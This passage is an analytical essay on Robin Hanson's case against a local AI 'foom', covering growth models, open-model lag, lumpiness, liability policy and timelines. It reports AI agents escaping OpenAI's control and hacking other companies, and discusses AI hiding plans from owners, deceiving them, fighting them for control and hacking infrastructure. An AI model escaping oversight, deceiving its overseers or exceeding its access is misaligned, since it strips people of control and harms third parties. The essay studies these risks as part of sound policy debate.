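*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, applies the same reasoning to AI. It starts from models in which ability A grows at a rate proportional to A^r. One of them treats A as computing efficiency, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run on its chips. In this model,

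r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, r is greater than 1 and ability goes to infinity in a finite time, as it does in Bostrom's hyperbolic example.

But real improvements come in rounds. A company has to design, build and test one system before that system can help build the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so ability cannot reach infinity however much each round adds. For ability to reach infinity, the rounds must keep getting shorter. If each takes half as long as the one before, like the doublings in Bostrom's example, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds also get shorter, but their total time has no limit, so ability never reaches infinity, though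 it may still grow faster than exponentially.

The paper's author thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and developing a better method of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) could take months. Software that organizes a model's work can improve within seconds, but it will probably soon stop improving unless the model changes too. The author finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over research, settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off.

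This makes foom within weeks harder to believe. To grow 10,000-fold in four weeks, a project with one-week rounds would need a tenfold gain in each round. If a round took four weeks, a single round would have to deliver the entire gain. The project would have to either rely on quick changes that don't require a new model or first make training much faster.

However, slow rounds also hold back the follower, so they don't close the gap. The paper warns that AI-driven research would widen the gap in ability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. But the paper does not model two competitors who learn from each other, so it leaves open whether the lag would stay at three months.

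### The gap in late 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days these models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

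*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public scores may therefore make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so these leaders can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). It doubles every 3.9 months for open models, which would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Such trends rarely last, but these suggest that the followers have recently been growing faster than the leaders.

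All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The true gap between these companies and the makers of open models is therefore probably larger than the gap in public scores.

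According to Mills, people at the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some would let outsiders benefit through products without giving them access to the models. Their motive is safety, but the effect would resemble the middle course between selling and hiding, because imitation would be harder while revenue continued. But at least two companies have such models, which counts against the idea of a single runaway project.

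Other evidence is more about how fast AI improves than about the gap between the leading project and its competitors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists minor examples of AI already helping with AI research, such as writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. These are early signs of the feedback that Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected. But competitors can use AI in their research too, so faster progress widens the gap only to the extent that competitors speed up less than the leader.

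Even a competitor that had not sped up would fall behind slowly by the standards of foom. Suppose the competitor's ability still doubles every six months, while the leader's now doubles every three. The leader would gain one doubling on the competitor every six months, and would need more than six years to gain 13.3 doublings, a factor of about 10,000.

The size of the developers matters to a different premise, that the project starts small. Hanson had in mind projects about as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets. Some of today's developers, such as Google and Amazon, are among the largest companies in the world. If such a company had one five-hundredth of the world's capacity, it would have to double about nine times relative to the rest of the world to match it. To do that in four weeks, it would still have to double about every three days. Over five years, it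 would have to double about every seven months, which is much easier to imagine but is no longer the local explosion that Hanson set out to deny.

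## Hanson's later case: large steps, probabilities and when to act

By 2018, Hanson had made lumpiness the center of the dispute, meaning the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. A project gains little on its rivals by taking a small step, but the first team to take a very large one could jump far ahead. Unusual lumpiness in AI progress was the main reason he could see for expecting one AI system to pull away from the rest. He thought research on innovation was strong evidence against it, because most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, though he accepted nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions.

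### A test using citations

Yudkowsky, who had cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence of large steps, asked on a podcast what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson answered in March 2018 that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, and that the same goes for one big advance in AI. He wrote that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

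He also proposed a test that people could run immediately. Bigger advances tend to attract more citations, so if machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields. He took his baseline from a paper published that month in *Science*. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines have the same roughly lognormal distribution. A paper with ten times the average is therefore about equally rare in most fields. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern.

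The common curve is still quite unequal, though no single paper dominates. If the natural logarithm of a paper's citations has a standard deviation of 1.1, the top 1% of papers collect about 11% of all citations, and the top 10% collect about 43%.

A few days later, Hanson added an objection of his own, that citations may depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose one field has five advances worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another has advances worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5,000. If researchers cite papers by rank alone, both fields would produce identical citation counts. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence. But the *Science* paper also describes a model in which papers attract citations partly because they already have many. If researchers in every field favor papers that are already well cited, citation patterns could look alike even where discoveries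 differ greatly in size.

Several readers pointed out that companies keep their most valuable advances secret, so nobody cites them. Hanson replied that the excitement about machine learning rested on published results, which the test could cover. That answer was good in 2018 but is weaker now that the leading companies hold back their strongest models.

Nobody appears to have published the comparison Hanson asked for. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. In September 2019 he repeated the citation argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with a group that studies the future of AI. He added that the best locomotives had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. He also said that mathematics has very powerful core results, yet its citations follow the same distribution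 as other fields'. This is a problem for his test, because if citations don't reveal that mathematics is lumpy, they might not reveal it for AI either.

### When only the last step counts

Many small gains can produce a sudden jump if they are useless until the last one is in place. One reader of the 2018 post gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. Each design improvement left the explosive yield at zero until the finished bomb raised it to 22 kilotons, though someone measuring the individual advances would have seen nothing unusual.

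Hanson grants that brain emulations could arrive this way, since the last few corrections could turn a useless model of a brain into a worker able to do most office jobs. Most software is different, because a half-finished program can often do something useful. Its makers can sell it early, and competitors can learn from it. Language models have developed in this second way, and companies made money from them while the models were still bad at many things. In 2017, Hanson allowed that other AI might also pass a natural threshold, beyond which a larger system would have abilities far out of proportion to its size.

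A threshold explains a jump in ability, but a takeover also depends on how long the first team is the only one past it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not take over the world. Hanson compared foom to the first atomic bomb only on the assumption that the bomb's builders also had the resources to conquer the world with it. The nuclear example is less reassuring if only the leader's growth speeds up after the threshold, because even a short lead could then be decisive.

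Another reader thought the relevant threshold was the point where AI can improve itself, and that smooth progress so far might only mean that nobody had reached it. Hanson answered that anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpiness is claiming that AI has already crossed some threshold. This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't rule out a threshold still ahead, since no record of past progress could.

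### Large steps and large bundles

A single system may also do a large bundle of tasks that separate products could do instead. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), which discusses Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes this kind of lumpiness from lumpiness in innovation.

Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, such as translation or image recognition, often supplied by different firms. Each service's task would be too narrow for it to gain much by taking over the world. Improving AI would itself be a set of services, with some systems learning how to do a job and others doing it, testing the results or monitoring what happens. The blogger Peter McCluskey remarked that this takes the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement, but he was only mildly persuaded. To cure cancer, for example, people would have to split the work into narrower goals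 and check them, which might delay the cure by hours or months compared with handing the whole job to one agent.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that separate services would come first, because they need less computing power, but that a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In image recognition and language, systems trained as a whole had already beaten systems assembled from parts. Another critic Hanson quotes argued that merging services is more efficient when many of them need the same abilities. Combining services for a new task would also require a broad understanding of the world.

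Hanson compared the question to a firm's decision to make something itself or buy it. Marx and Engels expected that a monopolist would take over each industry, and that the monopolists would then merge into a few giants. Economists have since found that firms do better making things in-house when the work needs close coordination with their central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were ignoring this history and the history of people underestimating how hard it is to build large programs without much internal structure.

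Shah's prediction has held up better than Drexler's so far, since one language model now does many jobs that used to need separate programs. Reading a contract and reading a bug report both require understanding language, and it would be wasteful to develop that ability twice. But combining many abilities in one system does not imply that progress comes in large steps. Several companies can each sell a general model and improve it every few months, which is roughly how the market works today.

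Bundling does weaken another of Hanson's arguments. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post from June 2022, he accepted that progress is often lumpy within a narrow technology but wrote that the lumps average out over a category as broad as mental tasks. Suppose there are 100 equally important kinds of mental task. A breakthrough that makes AI ten times as productive at one of them raises the average by only 9%. But a breakthrough in training a model that does all 100 can improve every task at once, so the lumps average out much less.

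### Should people wait?

Hanson's doubts about foom led him to argue that most work on AI risk was premature. In 2017, he wrote that foom was the main good reason for society as a whole, not just the people running AI projects, to worry about rogue AI so early. The only other reason he saw was a wish for the present generation to control all future ones, which he thought very hard to achieve and perhaps not worth trying. Firms and nations are already far more powerful than individuals, but law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, added that controlling a technology usually depends on its details, so nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars.

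In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson imagined a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to the right places. The firm would soon notice and replace it. He accepted that an AI running a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but argued that people have long experience with coups and that one firm's loss of control rarely threatens everyone else. A commenter in *Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a discussion of the post, objected that Hanson argued for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. The objection has some force, because outsiders can contain a coup when they are stronger than the plotters, and Hanson's opponents doubt that people would be stronger than the AI.

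In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson explained how lumpiness affects the case for waiting. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If everything depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% a year, or 5% over the next decade, which may be enough to justify early work. If progress is smooth, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter, but there is almost no chance of a surprise next year. A sequence of 100 discoveries, arriving at random two years apart on average, would produce about that much variation.

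The second case is reassuring only if we know the average time between discoveries. If the 100 discoveries came every two months instead of every two years, they would take about 17 years. Hanson said that nobody had a good sense of how much research was still needed, but he guessed that it was a lot.

He also argued that resources saved now could fund more work later, when people would understand the problem better. In an online discussion, he said that solving problems mostly takes total resources, not time. Someone replied that in software, output seemed closer to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. With base-10 logarithms, ten programmers working for 20 years would produce 20 units, while a hundred working for two years, the same total hours, would produce only four. The formula is a guess, and the same person thought that many independent teams might do better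 if the problem needed only one breakthrough. Still, some research has to wait for earlier research, and spending more later cannot make up for the lost time.

Others in the discussion argued that the work could be urgent without foom, because AI might take years to push people aside but economic incentives could make the process impossible to stop. Christiano did not consider foom highly likely, but gave a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within 20 years. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them.

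In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave for future AI to solve, and consider problems that arise early and opportunities that close early. For example, a rule about who may control powerful AI could be easier to agree on before anyone has such AI. This reason for acting early depends on change being fast, but it would still apply if the change happened everywhere at once.

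### Much less than one percent

In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI research, Hanson set out his expectations in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay in the online magazine Quillette. He thought the most likely future was lawful capitalism, in which many organizations supply competing AIs and change is rapid but mostly gradual. He took some fears seriously, including a fairly sudden shift to an AI-dominated economy in which most people lose their wages.

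In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson estimated the probability of foom at "much less than one percent" because the scenario "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions". In his account, an AI finds a new way to improve itself, much faster than any earlier method, that works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps working over many orders of magnitude. The AI also becomes an agent, its goals change radically, and its owners fail to notice.

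Multiplying the probabilities of assumptions this way can mislead if the assumptions are related. If six independent assumptions each have a 40% chance, the chance of all six is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. But if the first makes each of the others 80% likely, the chance is 0.4 × 0.8⁵, or about 13%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection to two of Hanson's assumptions, very lumpy advances and technologies that broadly improve abilities, since an AI good at improving itself might bring both. Hanson's figure also covers the whole chain of events up to disaster. A local explosion alone doesn't require an AI's goals to change or its owners to be careless, so it could be much more likely than his figure.

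Another commenter worried about AI "henchmen" powerful enough to act alone but not wise enough to understand what their masters meant. If a government in a crisis told such a system to weaken an enemy, it might hack the control systems of power plants, airports and dams, paralyzing the enemy country and killing millions within hours. The enemy might then respond in kind. This could all happen without foom. A reader in the LessWrong discussion, also titled *What are reasonable AI fears?*, likewise thought that many of the people whose fears Hanson had classed as fears of foom were worried about slower scenarios.

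### Would the owners notice?

Hanson thinks companies test and monitor valuable systems too closely to miss a radical change in one of them. When he argued this in early 2023, several LessWrong users replied that software testing is much worse than he assumed. The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for about two years in a widely used encryption library, and the Log4Shell flaw went unnoticed for about seven, even though both were in software that is easier to inspect than a language model.

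Hanson replied that his critics could not use an AI's superintelligence to explain why nobody noticed its early growth, because it would become superintelligent only after that growth. He added that businesses track revenue in great detail, so they would quickly investigate if customers started to leave. The first point is good, though an AI might not need superintelligence to hide things from people who cannot read its inner workings. Revenue tracking would expose a system that served its customers badly, but not one that behaved well until it was ready to act.

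Events in 2026 supported the critics on testing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave no public account until the end of that month, and the situation turned out to have been much worse than it first implied. So a leading developer can lose control of its agents for a time. But the agents did not outgrow the rest of the world, and people found out what they had done. Hanson would call this a near miss, and he had already proposed a way to deal with near misses.

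### Making near misses expensive

Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) offers a policy meant to help a lot if foom is likely and cost little if it is not. Hanson reasoned that for every catastrophe there would be many failed or partial versions, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and gets caught. If owners had to pay heavily for the harm in those cases, they would also take more care to avoid the worst one. They would be liable even if they had been careful, and would need insurance if they could not otherwise pay. The damages would be

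D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a multiplier above one, and N counts how many of eight conditions contributed. The conditions are self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring, greatly changed values, fighting the owners for control, and stealing other people's property. Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2, and an AI does $50 million of harm. With three conditions present, the owner pays $480 million. With all eight, the bill is about $15.4 billion.

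Yudkowsky commented that the scheme could help if governments enforced it worldwide. A LessWrong user objected that courts compensate people for harm, not risk, and that nobody can sue after extinction. Hanson had anticipated the second problem by targeting smaller harms, and he explained that a "near miss" meant an event in which somebody actually gets hurt.

McCluskey replied in June 2023 with a post called *Foom Liability*. He first thought the policy would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but he came to prefer it to a ban or a pause. He wanted the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He worried less about a company that knowingly ran a 5% risk of killing everyone than about one that was overconfident but would respond to an insurer's price. But he guessed that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because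 some accidents would cost more than any company could pay.

McCluskey thought the most likely result, at 55%, was a leaky ban that delayed AI by one to five years but left more of the work to reckless developers. He gave a 10% chance to the outcome he hoped for, a delay of a year or two with better safety research, and a 20% chance that companies would continue regardless. Overall, he estimated a 5% chance of an important safety benefit, which he considered a lot given the danger.

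Hanson returned to his liability proposal in June 2024, adding only that much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. He still described foom the same way and was still less worried than others about near-term doom. The proposal is in tension with his advice to wait, because owners will take more care only if the liability rules exist before the accidents. The same tension applies to his remedy for sudden job losses, insurance that pays out if AI takes most jobs. Neither policy requires much knowledge of how future AI will work, which may be why he was willing to recommend them early.

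### A century too long

In 2014, Hanson guessed that human-level machines were centuries away. In 2019, he said they were at least a century away, perhaps several. He distrusted surveys in which AI researchers predicted them within 40 or 50 years, because researchers gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He put more trust in researchers' accounts of the previous 20 years in their own specialties, where progress had been slow.

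A century now looks far too long. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, reports that many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. The group's later review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, still lists four reasons why the wait could be long, and its evidence includes AI's difficulty running a business. Hanson could fairly point to that difficulty, since he has always said that a real economy involves more kinds of problems than a demonstration does. But being weak at running a business in 2026 doesn't suggest that AI needs another hundred years.

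Hanson's mistake about timing doesn't refute his argument against a local explosion, which depends on whether one project grows faster than everyone else, not on when. Several companies could reach human-level AI a few months apart in 2030, or one team could reach it in 2200 and get far ahead of everyone else. Many AI safety researchers now expect something like the first scenario. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the researcher Steven Byrnes, who still believes in a local foom, complains that most of his colleagues regard the idea as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

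The mistake weakens his advice more. Hanson told AI Impacts that people should build up a research field only just before they need it, and that for now a dozen people keeping watch on AI risk could be enough. That was reasonable if human-level AI was a century away, but if it may be only a few years away, his rule implies that the field should already be large.
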